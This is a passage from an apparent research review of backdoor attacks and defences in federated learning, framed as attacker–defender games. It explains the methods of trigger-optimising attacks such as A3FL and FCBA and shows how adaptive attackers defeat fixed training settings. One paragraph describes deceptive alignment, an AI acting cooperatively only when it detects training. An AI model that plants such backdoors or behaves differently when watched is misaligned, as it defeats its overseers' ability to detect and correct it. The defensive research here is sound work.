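### One problem instead of two

Let h stand for the defender's whole configuration, and a for everything the attacker decides, including the trigger, the poison and the settings on compromised clients. The attacker's and defender's problems then combine into one:

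$$\min_{h \in H}\ \max_{a \in A(h)}\ \mathrm{BDA}(h,a)$$

$$H = \{h : \mathrm{MTA}_{\text{ideal}} - \mathrm{MTA}_{\text{def}}(h) \le \varepsilon_{\text{def}}\}$$

$$A(h) = \{a : \mathrm{MTA}_{\text{clean}}(h) - \mathrm{MTA}_{\text{poison}}(h,a) \le \varepsilon_{\text{adv}}\}$$

For each configuration within the defender's limit ε_def, the inner maximum gives the most successful attack within the attacker's limit ε_adv. The outer minimum selects the configuration whose worst case is lowest. Game theorists call this a leader–follower or Stackelberg game.

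Suppose, with invented figures, that the defender has three settings and the attacker has two attacks.

| | BDA under attack A | BDA under attack B | Worst case | Within ε_def? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting 1 | 20% | 90% | 90% | Yes |
| Setting 2 | 70% | 40% | 70% | Yes |
| Setting 3 | 10% | 10% | 10% | No |

Setting 3 resists both attacks but lowers main-task accuracy too far, so the defender has to choose between settings 1 and 2. A researcher who tested only attack A would recommend setting 1, where the BDA is 20%. An attacker who saw that choice would switch to attack B and reach 90%. Setting 2 is better against an attacker who adapts, because its BDA is at most 70%. Both settings average 55% over the two attacks, so comparing averages would not have revealed this difference.

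Changing either accuracy bound can change which setting is best for the defender. If the operator could accept the accuracy loss of setting 3, the worst case would fall from 70% to 10%. If attack B lowered accuracy by 3 points under setting 1 and the attacker's bound, ε_adv, were 2 points, the attacker could not use it there, and setting 1 would be the best choice. A defender can therefore benefit from a setting in which an attack noticeably lowers accuracy, even if the backdoor would still work.

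### What are order and secrecy worth?

If the attacker had to commit first, the defender could use setting 1 against attack A, for a BDA of 20%, and setting 2 against attack B, for a BDA of 40%. The attacker would choose B, so moving second would lower the defender's worst-case BDA from 70% to 40%.

A defender who has to move first can recover part of that by choosing at random and keeping the result secret. Suppose it uses setting 1 with probability p and setting 2 otherwise, and the attacker knows p but not the outcome. The expected BDA, in per cent, is

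$$\text{attack A: } 20p + 70(1-p) = 70 - 50p$$

$$\text{attack B: } 90p + 40(1-p) = 40 + 50p$$

Both attacks give 55% at p = 0.3. At any other value of p, the attacker could do better with one of them. At p = 0.5, for instance, attack B gives 65%.

The advantage disappears once the server broadcasts the result of the draw. The attacker then uses attack B against setting 1 and attack A against setting 2, and the expected BDA is 0.3 × 90 + 0.7 × 70 = 76%, which is worse than using setting 2 every time.

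| Situation | BDA |
|---|---|
| Only attack A exists | 20% |
| The attacker commits first and the defender responds | 40% |
| The defender draws a setting and keeps it secret | 55% on average |
| The defender announces setting 2 | 70% |
| The defender draws a setting and broadcasts it | 76% on average |

The 55% is an average over many draws. An operator who trains only one model could still draw setting 1, face attack B and end up with 90%.

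Training settings are hard to keep secret in federated learning because clients need them to train. Each client could instead choose its own. Lachnit and Karame tested this by having every client pick its learning rate, momentum, weight decay, batch size and number of epochs at random before training began. They ran two attacks against three aggregation rules. In four of the six runs, the model failed to converge and main-task accuracy stayed below 25%. They wanted to check whether honest clients could sensibly use different settings, but the result also makes this form of secrecy look impractical.

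The server's rule for combining updates is easier to hide, since it can stay on the server. But a hidden rule protects less if the attacker can try again. In the example, a client removed after attack A fails could reconnect and try attack B. *Integrating Identity-Based Identification against Adaptive Adversaries in Federated Learning* proposes a cryptographic identity check to keep removed clients out. The check works only if attackers cannot easily obtain new identities.

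Order and secrecy would not matter if one setting were best against every attack. If setting 2 held attack A to 15% instead of 70%, the defender could announce it and lose nothing. Lachnit and Karame report that well-chosen settings for honest clients improved resistance to every attack they tested, which suggests that in practice one setting may sometimes come close to being best against all attacks.

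### The objection to Mithridates

Mithridates, the hyperparameter search described earlier, in effect fills in only one column of such a table, the one for its stand-in backdoor. Lachnit and Karame object that the attacker in this test uses the same hyperparameters as everyone else and cannot change them in response. The search therefore does not test malicious clients who pick their own learning rate or train for more epochs.

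Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov have a partial answer, because they designed the stand-in to be easier to learn than any realistic backdoor. If it were the worst case for the defender under every configuration, a configuration that resisted it would resist the other backdoors too. This argument is reasonable for the attacker they consider, who controls part of the data but not the training, and so has no hyperparameters to adapt. They explicitly exclude attacks on the training infrastructure.

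The argument fails when attackers run their own training. A malicious client can strengthen a backdoor by training on it longer or scaling up its update, even if the trigger is hard to learn. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also discuss using Mithridates in federated learning, where this objection applies to any client that does more than poison its data.

### A game with measured payoffs

The figures in the example are invented. Kallas, Le Roux and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic safeguarding*, filled in a much larger table by training and testing networks on handwritten digits. Their attacker wants the network to read every digit as a 3. It blends a faint pattern, either a wave or a gradual ramp in brightness, into some of the training images of threes, and leaves the labels alone. The defender tries to remove the pattern from each image before the trained network sees it:

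$$\tilde x = (1-\Delta)\,x + \Delta\,t \qquad\qquad x_{\text{cleaned}} = \frac{x_{\text{in}} - \Delta_{\text{def}}\,\hat t}{1-\Delta_{\text{def}}}$$

Here x is the original image, t the trigger pattern and Δ the strength of the blend. The incoming image is x_in, and the defender subtracts its own estimate of the pattern, t̂, at strength Δ_def. If a pixel has brightness 0.6 and the trigger has brightness 0.2 at that point, blending at strength 0.5 gives 0.4. A defender with a perfect estimate and the right strength recovers the original value, (0.4 − 0.1)/0.5 = 0.6. But the defender doesn't know which images carry the trigger, and the same operation on an untouched pixel of 0.6 gives 1.0, so strong cleaning damages ordinary images.

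The attacker faces a trade-off as well, because Kallas and colleagues assume that a stronger attack gives more away. If the attacker poisons a share α of the threes, the defender's estimate is

$$\hat t = \alpha\Delta\,t + (1-\alpha\Delta)\times\text{noise}$$

When half the threes are poisoned at strength 0.2, the estimate is one tenth trigger and nine tenths noise, but the trigger's share rises to half when all of them are poisoned at strength 0.5.

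The payoff combines the two measures in a single number:

$$u_A = \begin{cases}\mathrm{BDA} & \text{if } \mathrm{MTA} > 90\%\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases} \qquad\qquad u_D = -u_A$$

The game is zero-sum, meaning one side's gain is the other's loss. The defender does not deploy a model with accuracy below 90%, so the attacker gains nothing from one. A clean network reached 99.07%, so this threshold allows a drop of about 9 points. Kallas and colleagues acknowledge that a drop of 1 or 2 points is more usual, and say they chose a loose threshold to capture a wider range of possible solutions.

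They find each side's best strategy by linear programming, a standard method for optimising a linear quantity under linear constraints. For settings 1 and 2 in the earlier example, the defender's program is

$$\min\ v \quad \text{subject to} \quad 20p_1 + 70p_2 \le v,\quad 90p_1 + 40p_2 \le v,\quad p_1 + p_2 = 1,\quad p_1, p_2 \ge 0$$

There is one inequality for each attack, and v is the worst expected BDA. The solution is p₁ = 0.3, p₂ = 0.7 and v = 55, as before. The attacker's program maximises the BDA that the attacker can guarantee. It also gives 55%, with each attack used half the time. Neither side can gain by changing its probabilities, so this pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium.

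Kallas and colleagues solved three versions of their game. In the simplest, the attacker chooses the strength of the trigger in training and in use, and the defender chooses the strength of the cleaning. The next version lets the attacker choose the poisoning rate too. In the last, the defender also chooses what share of images to clean. These are the equilibrium results for the ramp trigger:

| Version | Success score | Accuracy |
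|---|---|---|
| Fixed poisoning rate (half the threes) | 10.6% | 94.6% |
| Attacker chooses the rate | 11.1% | 94.2% |
| Defender also chooses what share to clean | 9.7% | 91.6% |

The attacker did best when it used the wave while the defender tried to remove a ramp. Even then, the highest success score at any equilibrium where the defender deployed the model was 12.0%.

Both sides usually randomised their strategies. With the wave trigger and a free choice of poisoning rate, the attacker poisoned 20% of the threes at strength 0.2 in about 85% of cases, then used the trigger at a strength of 0.05. The defender mostly cleaned at strengths of 0.04 or 0.06, but used the maximum of 0.5 about a quarter of the time. Kallas and colleagues conclude that using full capacity is not always the best strategy for either side. For the attacker, this conclusion depends partly on the assumed formula for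 the defender's estimate, so it is weaker evidence about real attacks than a measurement would be.

The success scores also need a baseline. In the simplest version, with the wave trigger and half the threes poisoned, the network classified 95.7% of triggered images correctly, and 11.5% counted as successes for the attacker. These add up to more than 100%, so some images must count as both, and those must be genuine threes. About a tenth of the test digits are threes, so a network with no backdoor would score about 10%. The score also averages results on triggered and ordinary images. The attacker gained almost nothing at these equilibria, but that may reflect the weakness of this attack more than the value of equilibrium play.

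Under this payoff, the defender's utility is never above zero, so a ruined model is the best result it can get. With the wave trigger in 5% of the threes, the defender at equilibrium cleans at full strength, which lowers accuracy to 81.2%, and then withholds the model. Under the constraint with ε_def, that configuration would be infeasible, like setting 3. Kallas and colleagues treat this kind of outcome as a win for the defender, but they acknowledge that a zero-sum game cannot properly describe cases in which both sides lose.

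Kallas and colleagues' model also differs from federated learning in the order of play. In the model, both players commit without seeing the other's choice, so the equilibrium corresponds to the 55% in the example, not the 70%. A server that broadcasts its settings would have to solve the leader–follower problem, where secret probabilities don't help.

### When the defender can tune again

The order can also favour the defender, because poison is often already in the data when a developer tunes the model. *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2023) argues that earlier studies exaggerated the damage because they kept the hyperparameters constant however much poison the attacker added. In practice, a developer who saw the error rise would tune them again.

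The hyperparameter they study controls regularisation, a penalty that discourages large weights:

$$L(\theta) + \frac{e^{\lambda}}{2}\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

A higher λ makes the model depend less on any one training example. In a demonstration with 32 training points in two classes, one mislabelled point moved the boundary between the classes a long way when there was no penalty, but hardly at all when e^λ was 20.

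Their developer also has a small set of trusted data, D_val, and uses it to choose λ. The attacker knows the data, the model and the tuning procedure, and chooses the poison P to do as much harm as possible:

$$\min_{\lambda}\ \max_{P}\ L\big(D_{\text{val}};\,\theta(\lambda,P)\big)$$

θ(λ, P) is the model that results from training on the poisoned data, as in the nested problem for data poisoning. To approximate a solution, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues train the model for a limited number of steps and calculate how the loss on trusted data would change with each poisoned pixel and with λ. They adjust the pixels to raise that loss and λ to lower it, then train again, repeating the cycle 120 to 180 times. For the digit images, each batch of 350 poisoned examples has 274,400 pixel values to adjust. The method may find only a locally best solution.

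They tested it on three two-class problems: zeros against eights, trousers against pullovers, and aeroplanes against frogs. Each had 5,000 training images and 500 trusted ones, or 1,000 for the aeroplanes and frogs. The attacker replaced up to 1,750 training images, or 35%, and the results are averages over ten random splits of the data. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues plot the test errors as curves, which show this pattern for logistic regression, a simple linear classifier:

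| Choice of λ | Error without poison | Effect of heavy poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Low | Large rise |
| Tuned once, on clean data | Low | Large rise |
| Fixed at a very high value | Higher | Moderate rise |
| Tuned again on trusted data | Low | Moderate rise |

As the attacker added poison, the re-tuned λ rose and then levelled off. Small neural networks, with 25,393 or 198,785 parameters, gained even more from re-tuning. A larger trusted set did not always help, because the attacker in this worst case can use it too.

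These attacks lower overall accuracy without using a trigger, so they are not backdoors, and the experiments do not measure BDA. This matters because re-tuning works only when the harm shows up in the loss on trusted data. A backdoor attacker who stays within ε_adv keeps ordinary accuracy almost unchanged, so a developer who tunes λ on trusted images without triggers has no reason to raise it. In the earlier example, the defender who moves second gets the BDA down to 40% only because it can tell which attack it faces. A developer who knows neither the trigger nor whether an attack has happened gains much less from moving second.

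### What if the attacker cannot choose the trigger?

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, let the attacker see the defence in advance but take away the choice of trigger. They study functions that answer 0 or 1 to a string of n bits. The defender's task is to decide, while the model is in use, whether a particular input activates a backdoor. The game has five steps:

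1. The defender commits to a detection strategy, which the attacker knows.
2. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs, D, and an original function f from a given class of functions.
3. Chance draws the trigger x* from D.
4. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class.
5. With equal probability, the defender receives either f with a new random input or f* with the trigger, and has to say which.

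The backdoored function has to satisfy

$$\Pr_{x \sim D}[f^*(x) \ne f(x)] \le \varepsilon \qquad \text{and} \qquad f^*(x^*) \ne f(x^*)$$

The class is "ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ" if some detection strategy wins with probability at least 1 − δ whatever the attacker does. Guessing wins with probability 1/2. The limit ε plays a similar role to ε_adv. If f is always right, ε is the largest accuracy drop the attacker is allowed to cause.

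The defender still commits first, reveals its strategy and has to face every attack. Without the random draw, however, the attacker could make the original and backdoored functions impossible to tell apart. The defense fails even if the attacker only sees the trigger before choosing f, as Christiano and colleagues show with functions that output 1 on exactly one input.

Suppose the inputs are the 1,024 strings of 10 bits, all equally likely. If the attacker knows x* in advance, it can choose an f that outputs 1 only on x*, and an f* that outputs 1 only on some other random string. Either way, the defender sees a function that outputs 1 on a single random string, along with an unrelated random input, so it can only guess.

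In the correct order, the attacker has to choose f first, and the trigger is almost always an input on which f returns 0. To change that output, f* must return its single 1 on the trigger. The defender can then report a backdoor whenever the function returns 1 on the given input, and will be wrong in only about one game in 1,024.

The main theorem gives the best confidence any defender can achieve with unlimited computing time:

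$$\max\!\left(\tfrac12,\ 1 - \Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\right)$$

The number d is the class's VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible the class is. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class's functions can label in every possible way. The symbol Θ means the formula is exact up to a constant factor for large d. Reliable defence is possible when ε is much smaller than 1/d.

The defender checks a suspicious input by relearning the function from random examples. It labels a batch of random inputs with the function it received, uses them to predict the answer on the suspicious input, and repeats this with new batches. If most predictions disagree with the function's answer, the defender flags the input.

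Suppose d is 100 and ε is 0.001%. A batch of 20,000 inputs then has at most a 20% chance of containing an input on which f and f* differ. A learner trained on an untouched batch mispredicts a random input at most about 0.5% of the time. With enough batches, the bounds in the proof imply that the defender loses at most about 1.5% of games. If ε is 0.1% instead, the batches have to shrink to about 200 inputs, and the guarantee no longer holds.

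This calculation also shows why the random trigger helps. The learner's 0.5% error rate is an average over random inputs, and it may be wrong nearly every time on a few of them. An attacker who could choose the trigger would pick one of those inputs. If the trigger is chosen at random, the learner has only a 0.5% chance of getting it wrong.

The limit on ε is also needed. Suppose the class can label some set of d inputs in every possible way. An attacker who can use those inputs can change the answer on the trigger alone, and the answers on the other inputs don't reveal the change. If the d inputs are equally likely, this changes the answer on a fraction 1/d of them.

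The general strategy can take exponentially long, so Christiano and colleagues also ask what a defender can do in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. If an algorithm can learn a class efficiently from random examples, a defender can protect that class efficiently by the same method of relearning and voting. Christiano and colleagues show that the reverse does not hold by constructing a class that is easy to defend but hard to learn, in a model where programs can consult a shared source of random answers.

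Decision trees are a more natural case in which defence is faster than learning. A decision tree reads one input bit at a time until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. When all inputs are equally likely, the defender only has to check the depth of the leaf the input reaches. In a tree with at most 1,000 leaves, the probability that a random input reaches a leaf at depth 30 or more is at most 1,000/2³⁰, about one in a million.

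Suppose the trigger reaches a leaf at depth k in the original tree and one at depth k* in the backdoored tree. The two trees disagree on every input that reaches both of those leaves, and these inputs make up at least a fraction 2^−(k+k*) of all inputs. If ε is below 2⁻⁶⁰, k + k* must be more than 60. Since k is almost certainly below 30, k* must be above 30, and the defender can flag any input that reaches a leaf that deep. The check takes no longer than running the tree once.

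Christiano and colleagues prove that, for general programs represented as Boolean circuits of polynomial size, no polynomial-time defender can do noticeably better than guessing, under two standard assumptions from cryptography. One is that programs can be efficiently scrambled so that nobody can efficiently tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs with the same behaviour. Their attacker takes a program whose answers look random, makes a copy with the answer at the trigger flipped, and scrambles both. The defender has the complete code but cannot find the change in a reasonable time. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a construction, though a trained network could still be obscure in a less formal sense.

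Most of the attacks described so far fall outside the positive theorems because their attackers choose the trigger. A stop sign with a yellow square is not a random draw from ordinary traffic photographs, so a relearned model may not classify it reliably. Christiano and colleagues see the same gap in deceptive alignment, the problem that led them to study backdoors. There, an AI system would behave cooperatively while it detects signs of training and uncooperatively otherwise, and the triggering input would not be a random draw either. They are therefore more hopeful about defences that examine how a model computes its answer, as the check on leaf depth does.

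## How far can fixed but well-chosen settings limit an adaptive attacker in federated learning?

If a server has to announce its training settings in advance, those settings must withstand an attacker who has read them. Earlier research offers little guidance on choosing them. Lachnit and Karame started from 182 papers on attacks and defences at leading conferences between 2019 and 2024, and kept the 15 that presented a new backdoor attack on federated classifiers and had public code. Researchers had tuned the malicious clients to suit each attack, training them for 1 to 15 epochs a round. For honest clients, most reused 2 epochs and a momentum of 0.9 (momentum carries part of each training step into the next), while learning rates and batch sizes varied with no visible consensus.

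These choices can make an attack look stronger than it is. *A3FL* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2023) presented an attack that keeps redesigning its trigger during training. In its experiments, the honest clients' learning rate dropped suddenly to 0.002 just as the attack began, so honest training could do little to undo the backdoor. Lachnit and Karame re-ran the attack, changing only the honest clients' learning rate, which they held at 0.02. BDA after the attack fell by about 42% and the 50%-lifespan by up to 79%. MTA also fell by up to 9.7%, which few operators would accept, but the test shows that some of A3FL's durability came from the honest clients' settings.

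### Why the honest learning rate matters

Lachnit and Karame explain the effect with a model that merges all honest clients into one group and all malicious clients into another. If a share α of the clients is malicious and each group takes one training step, averaging gives

$$\theta^{t} = \theta^{t-1} - (1-\alpha)\,\eta_b \nabla F_b(\theta^{t-1}) - \alpha\,\eta_m \nabla F_m(\theta^{t-1})$$

F_b and F_m are the losses of the honest and malicious groups, and η_b and η_m are their learning rates. Suppose that 10% of clients are malicious and that the two groups' gradients have equal length and point in opposite directions. The honest gradient then has weight 0.9η_b in the combined update and the malicious gradient has weight 0.1η_m, so the attacker prevails only if η_m is more than nine times η_b. The attacker needs a rate above 0.45 when the honest rate is 0.05, and above 4.5 when it is 0.5.

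Raising η_b does not by itself limit an attacker who can raise η_m in step with it, because the balance between the groups stays the same. The attacker is still limited because very large steps make training unstable. Another reason, according to Lachnit and Karame, is that a high learning rate helps a network learn general features and makes it less likely to memorise a trigger.

The paper tests this idea on a very small network that compares two numbers, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1. The attacker wants the network to give the wrong answer whenever both are positive and x₁ is larger. Averaged over 200 rounds, the attacker's loss rose with the honest learning rate. Raising the malicious learning rate helped the attacker less and less, which suggests that a high enough honest rate keeps the attacker's loss above some minimum. The paper calls this an analytical result, but it is a simulation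 and proves no bound.

The toy problem also favours the defender. If the inputs are spread evenly, an eighth of them fall in the region the attacker wants misclassified, so honest clients hold many correctly labelled examples of the "trigger" and train against it. They would have no such examples if the trigger were a pixel patch that never occurs in ordinary data.

### Four attacks and five settings

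In the main experiments, a hundred clients shared the real images of the CIFAR-10 training set, with different mixtures of classes, and trained a ResNet20, a small image network. Ten clients took part in each round and ten of the hundred were malicious, so a round had one malicious client on average and about a third of rounds had none. The server used plain federated averaging. After 1,000 clean rounds, accuracy was 86.06%. The attack then ran for 200 rounds, and honest training continued for 4,000 more. Unless a test varied them, honest clients used a learning rate of 0.1, a momentum of 0.9, a batch size of 64, 2 epochs and a weight decay of 0.0005, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step. The learning rate shrank by 0.1% a round, so it had fallen to about 37% of its starting value when the attack began.

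Lachnit and Karame chose the four most recent attacks from their survey. A3FL is the strongest. Each malicious client looks for a trigger δ that works on the current shared model θ and also on a second model, θ′, which the client has trained to ignore that trigger:

$$\delta^{*} = \arg\min_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}\big[L(x\oplus\delta,\,y_t;\,\theta) + w\,L(x\oplus\delta,\,y_t;\,\theta')\big]$$

$$\theta' = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\big[L(x\oplus\delta,\,y;\,\theta)\big]$$

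Here x ⊕ δ is an image with the trigger added, y is its true label, yₜ is the attacker's label and w is a weight. Zhang and colleagues reason that the attacker cannot predict what honest clients or the server will do, so it should prepare for the worst case, in which the server knows the trigger and trains the model to unlearn it.

Chameleon trains the model to represent triggered images much like images of the target class, so the backdoor fades more slowly. DarkFed uses synthetic images, so the attacker needs no data from the real task. FCBA splits a trigger into four parts, trains on 14 combinations of them, and scales up the malicious updates. The original FCBA needs 14 malicious clients, but Lachnit and Karame had only ten, so they had each client pick a combination at random.

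They varied one setting at a time for both honest and malicious clients. For each honest value, they recorded the highest BDA across the malicious values tested. The table shows how many percentage points this maximum fell.

| Change in the honest setting | A3FL | Chameleon | DarkFed | FCBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate, 0.05 → 0.5 | 4.3 | 51.8 | 41.3 | 32.3 |
| Momentum, 0.8 → 0.99 | 6.3 | 18.4 | 10.3 | 26.8 |
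| Epochs, 2 → 20 | 13.0 | 62.2 | 35.5 | 27.3 |
| Batch size, 128 → 32 | 3.9 | 23.7 | 67.3 | – |
| Weight decay, 0.0001 → 0.001 | 1.8 | 4.7 | 14.5 | 9.9 |

The missing entry is for FCBA, which behaved differently when the batch size changed. Some combinations of large honest and small malicious batches left the model with 10% accuracy and a BDA near zero.

More epochs and smaller batches both give honest clients more training steps per round, so their updates carry more weight in the average. Neither change reduces accuracy much. Except under FCBA, MTA changed by less than 3 points with the number of epochs and less than 1 point with the batch size. A learning rate of 0.2 gave about the same MTA as 0.05, but lower BDA.

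Raising momentum to 0.99 lowered MTA much more, by up to 24.8 points. If successive gradients are similar, a momentum of 0.99 makes a client's fourteenth step about 13 times as long as it would be without momentum, compared with about 5 times at 0.8.

None of these changes lowered A3FL's BDA by more than 13 points, perhaps because its trigger is built to survive the kind of retraining that they strengthen. But the higher learning rate cut A3FL's longest 50%-lifespan by 87%, and the higher weight decay, which barely changed BDA during the attack, cut it by 96%. Faster or more strongly regularised honest training removes the backdoor sooner once the malicious clients have gone.

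### What the regression can show

Lachnit and Karame also fitted a linear regression to these results, with the five honest settings as explanatory variables. A higher learning rate and more epochs were associated with significantly lower BDA. Batch size and weight decay were also significant for BDA after the attack and for lifespan. The honest settings accounted for less than a fifth of the variation in each measure (R² values of 0.191, 0.163 and 0.166).

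These effects can be real despite the low R², because the regression leaves out which attack was running and what the malicious clients did, and both matter a great deal. But the regression cannot predict BDA for a particular configuration, and a straight line poorly describes an effect that levels off. The p-values are also calculated as if the runs were independent, although many share an attack and most of their settings. Runs in which the model collapsed also have a low BDA, so a setting can look protective partly because it makes collapse more likely.

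Ignoring momentum is the choice the regression supports least. Lachnit and Karame left momentum out of their later search because its effect was not significant, but for a typical change in momentum, the confidence interval runs from a 5.4-point fall in BDA to a 0.9-point rise, which is compatible with a useful reduction. The loss of up to 24.8 points of MTA is a better reason not to raise momentum.

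### Attackers who choose their own settings

Lachnit and Karame built two adaptive attackers to test fixed honest settings. The greedy attacker takes each honest setting separately and uses the malicious value that worked best against it in the earlier runs. For example, when honest clients use a learning rate of 0.2, the greedy A3FL attacker uses 0.4. The stochastic attacker tunes all its settings together with NSGA-II, an evolutionary search for Pareto frontiers. Each attacker had two versions, one that maximised BDA with no limit on the accuracy drop and one with the limit, ε_adv, set to 5 points.

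On the defender's side, they searched 24 combinations of honest settings for the Pareto frontier between MTA and BDA. They repeated the search for each attack, with plain averaging and with four defences. Besides Krum and Bulyan, they tested Multi-Krum, which averages several of the most typical updates, and FoolsGold, which reduces the influence of clients whose updates resemble one another too closely, on the theory that colluding clients send similar updates. Along the frontiers, lower BDA consistently came with lower MTA. One configuration did well against all the attacks and defences:

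| Honest setting | Default | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| Momentum | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Weight decay | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| Epochs per round | 2 | 10 |
| Batch size | 64 | 32 |

With about 500 images per client, this raises the number of training steps per round from about 16 to about 160. Lachnit and Karame say that the change adds little or no computation overall, because the model reaches 80% accuracy in 164 rounds instead of 247. But their figures imply more work for the clients, since a client that took part in every round would make 1,640 passes through its data instead of 494. Although the server and clients exchange a third fewer updates, the extra work matters on a phone, especially if the server drops clients that miss its deadline.

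The search for the frontier has a larger weakness. To save computing time, it used only the greedy attacker, which Lachnit and Karame describe as a close approximation of the stochastic one. Against the recommended settings, it often was not:

| Attack and defence | BDA, greedy | BDA, stochastic |
|---|---|---|
| A3FL, Bulyan | 29.6% | 86.6% |
| A3FL, Krum | 7.5% | 57.4% |
| A3FL, FoolsGold | 52.5% | 72.8% |
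| DarkFed, no defence | 0.2% | 16.7% |

In the last row, the greedy attacker combined settings that each worked well alone but together reduced the model's accuracy to 11.4%. In all four cases, the greedy attacker fell far short of the worst case. The recommended settings may still be a good choice, but the frontier doesn't establish that they are the best of the 24.

### The headline result

Lachnit and Karame report that, with no defence, their settings reduce A3FL's BDA by up to 20.9 percentage points and its 50%-lifespan by 98.6%, at a cost of 2.9 points of MTA. These runs used a shorter attack of 100 rounds, followed by 1,000 honest rounds. With the settings from the original A3FL paper, BDA averaged 95.6% during the attack and MTA 86.9%. The results under the recommended settings depend on the attacker:

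| Adaptive attacker | BDA | Reduction (points) | MTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, no bound | 81.9% | 13.7 | 83.4% |
| Greedy, ε_adv = 5 points | 80.2% | 15.4 | 83.4% |
| Stochastic, no bound | 85.3% | 10.3 | 79.8% |
| Stochastic, ε_adv = 5 points | 74.7% | 20.9 | 84.0% |

The 20.9-point reduction is against the weakest of the four attackers. The greedy attacker with the same bound reached 80.2%, so the reduction against the stronger bounded attacker is 15.4 points. The stochastic search covers all the settings jointly and should have done at least as well, so it stopped short of the maximum. The reduction is 10.3 points against an attacker who doesn't care about accuracy.

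Even at the lowest BDA in the table, 74.7%, the backdoor works on about three quarters of triggered images. This figure needs a small correction for the baseline. Under the recommended settings, BDA for the weaker attacks settles at about 10.3% after the attack, in models that are about 87% accurate. Lachnit and Karame call 10% the rate of random guessing, but it looks more like the baseline that results from counting triggered images that already belong to the target class. If so, a BDA of 74.7% means that the attack succeeds on about 72% of images from the other nine classes.

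The fall in lifespan is more impressive. Under the original settings, the backdoor stayed above 50% for all 1,000 rounds observed, so its true lifespan may have been longer. Under the recommended settings, it lasted at most 14 rounds. A shorter lifespan helps a server only if the attacker stops attacking. Zhang and colleagues consider it impractical to attack a production system continuously, which is why they value durability. But an attacker who keeps control of ten clients and goes unnoticed can keep renewing the backdoor, and the server would be distributing a model with a BDA of 75% to 85% throughout.

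The comparison also changes both sides' settings at once, from the original attack on the original honest settings to an adapted attack on the new ones. An adapted attack might have done better than the published one on the original settings, in which case the comparison understates how much the recommended settings help. FCBA, at 52.6%, had much more room to improve than A3FL, at 95.6%.

### Which accuracy bounds allow these settings?

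The cost of 2.9 points compares two models under attack, so it mixes the effect of the settings with damage done by the attacker. Other comparisons in the same results give different costs:

| Reference: original settings | MTA, original | MTA, recommended | Cost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A3FL, during the attack | 86.9% | 84.0% | 2.9 |
| A3FL, after the attack | 86.9% | 86.8% | 0.1 |
| Chameleon, during the attack | 88.9% | 84.7% | 4.2 |
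| Chameleon, after the attack | 90.5% | 86.9% | 3.6 |

The honest settings from the Chameleon paper show that an undefended model could reach at least 90.5% accuracy on this task, so 3.6 points is a fairer estimate of the accuracy lost than 0.1. Lachnit and Karame report that plain averaging, FoolsGold and Multi-Krum each lose at most 5 points when there is no attack.

An operator with an ε_def of 2 points would therefore have to reject the recommended settings, unless its current model was no better than the one in the A3FL experiments. With a bound of 3 points, it could accept the headline drop in accuracy but not the 3.6-point drop, and with a bound of 5 it could accept every drop. Operators could look for a milder configuration, but the search covered only 10 or 20 epochs and batches of 16 or 32, so the frontier doesn't cover settings closer to the default.

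There is a more serious loss that cannot be seen in averages over the four attacks. These are the results for the stochastic attacker with no accuracy bound. The first figure in each cell is for the original settings and the second is for the recommended ones.

| Attack | BDA, no defence | MTA, no defence | BDA, FoolsGold | MTA, FoolsGold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A3FL | 95.6% → 85.3% | 86.9% → 79.8% | 95.0% → 72.8% | 85.4% → 85.5% |
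| Chameleon | 72.3% → 12.3% | 88.9% → 84.7% | 71.5% → 11.6% | 88.6% → 85.4% |
| DarkFed | 22.4% → 16.7% | 84.2% → 84.3% | 12.2% → 12.7% | 84.9% → 85.4% |
| FCBA | 52.6% → 3.4% | 63.3% → 11.6% | 39.4% → 23.5% | 82.9% → 85.2% |

The fixed settings' clear success is against Chameleon, whose BDA falls almost to the baseline with or without FoolsGold. DarkFed was weak to begin with. The fall in FCBA's BDA to 3.4% with no defence is not a success, because the model's accuracy had collapsed to 11.6%, about the level of random guessing. An attacker bound by ε_adv could not use FCBA this way, and neither adaptive attacker found settings that met the bound. A saboteur not bound by ε_adv could, though no plausible ε_def allows accuracy that low.

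This collapse increases the reported average fall in BDA, which is 31.3 points across the four attacks with no defence, but 25.3 without FCBA. It also weakens Lachnit and Karame's suggestion that good settings may make a separate defence unnecessary, which rests partly on similar average BDAs with and without one. FoolsGold prevents the collapse and lowers BDA for A3FL with no loss of accuracy relative to the original settings, so combining it with the recommended settings looks much safer than using those settings alone. The other defences are less attractive. For example, Krum with the recommended settings left MTA between 55% and 62%.

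### Beyond four attacks on small images

Lachnit and Karame say that their results are limited to image classification and that the best values may differ for other networks, but they expect the general trends to carry over. Some of their tests support this, since raising the honest learning rate also reduced FCBA's success on two larger networks and on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. On Tiny-ImageNet, however, raising the rate from 0.05 to 0.5 lowered maximum BDA by 19.5 points and MTA by up to 20.8, so there was much less room to gain resistance by raising the learning rate on this harder task. They did not repeat these tests with A3FL, the attack that best withstood the settings on CIFAR-10.

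The approach fails against a fifth attack, IBA, which trains a network to produce a different trigger for each image. Lachnit and Karame left IBA out of their main comparison because it partly resembles an adversarial example, which needs no backdoor. For every honest learning rate they tried, at least one malicious rate kept IBA's BDA above 50% for the full 4,000 rounds after the attack. Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) observed in *BackFed*, a benchmark for federated backdoors, that optimised triggers of this kind could succeed on up to 60% of CIFAR-10 test images before the attacker had poisoned anything. Training settings that help a model forget a backdoor cannot remove this weakness, because it exists without a backdoor.

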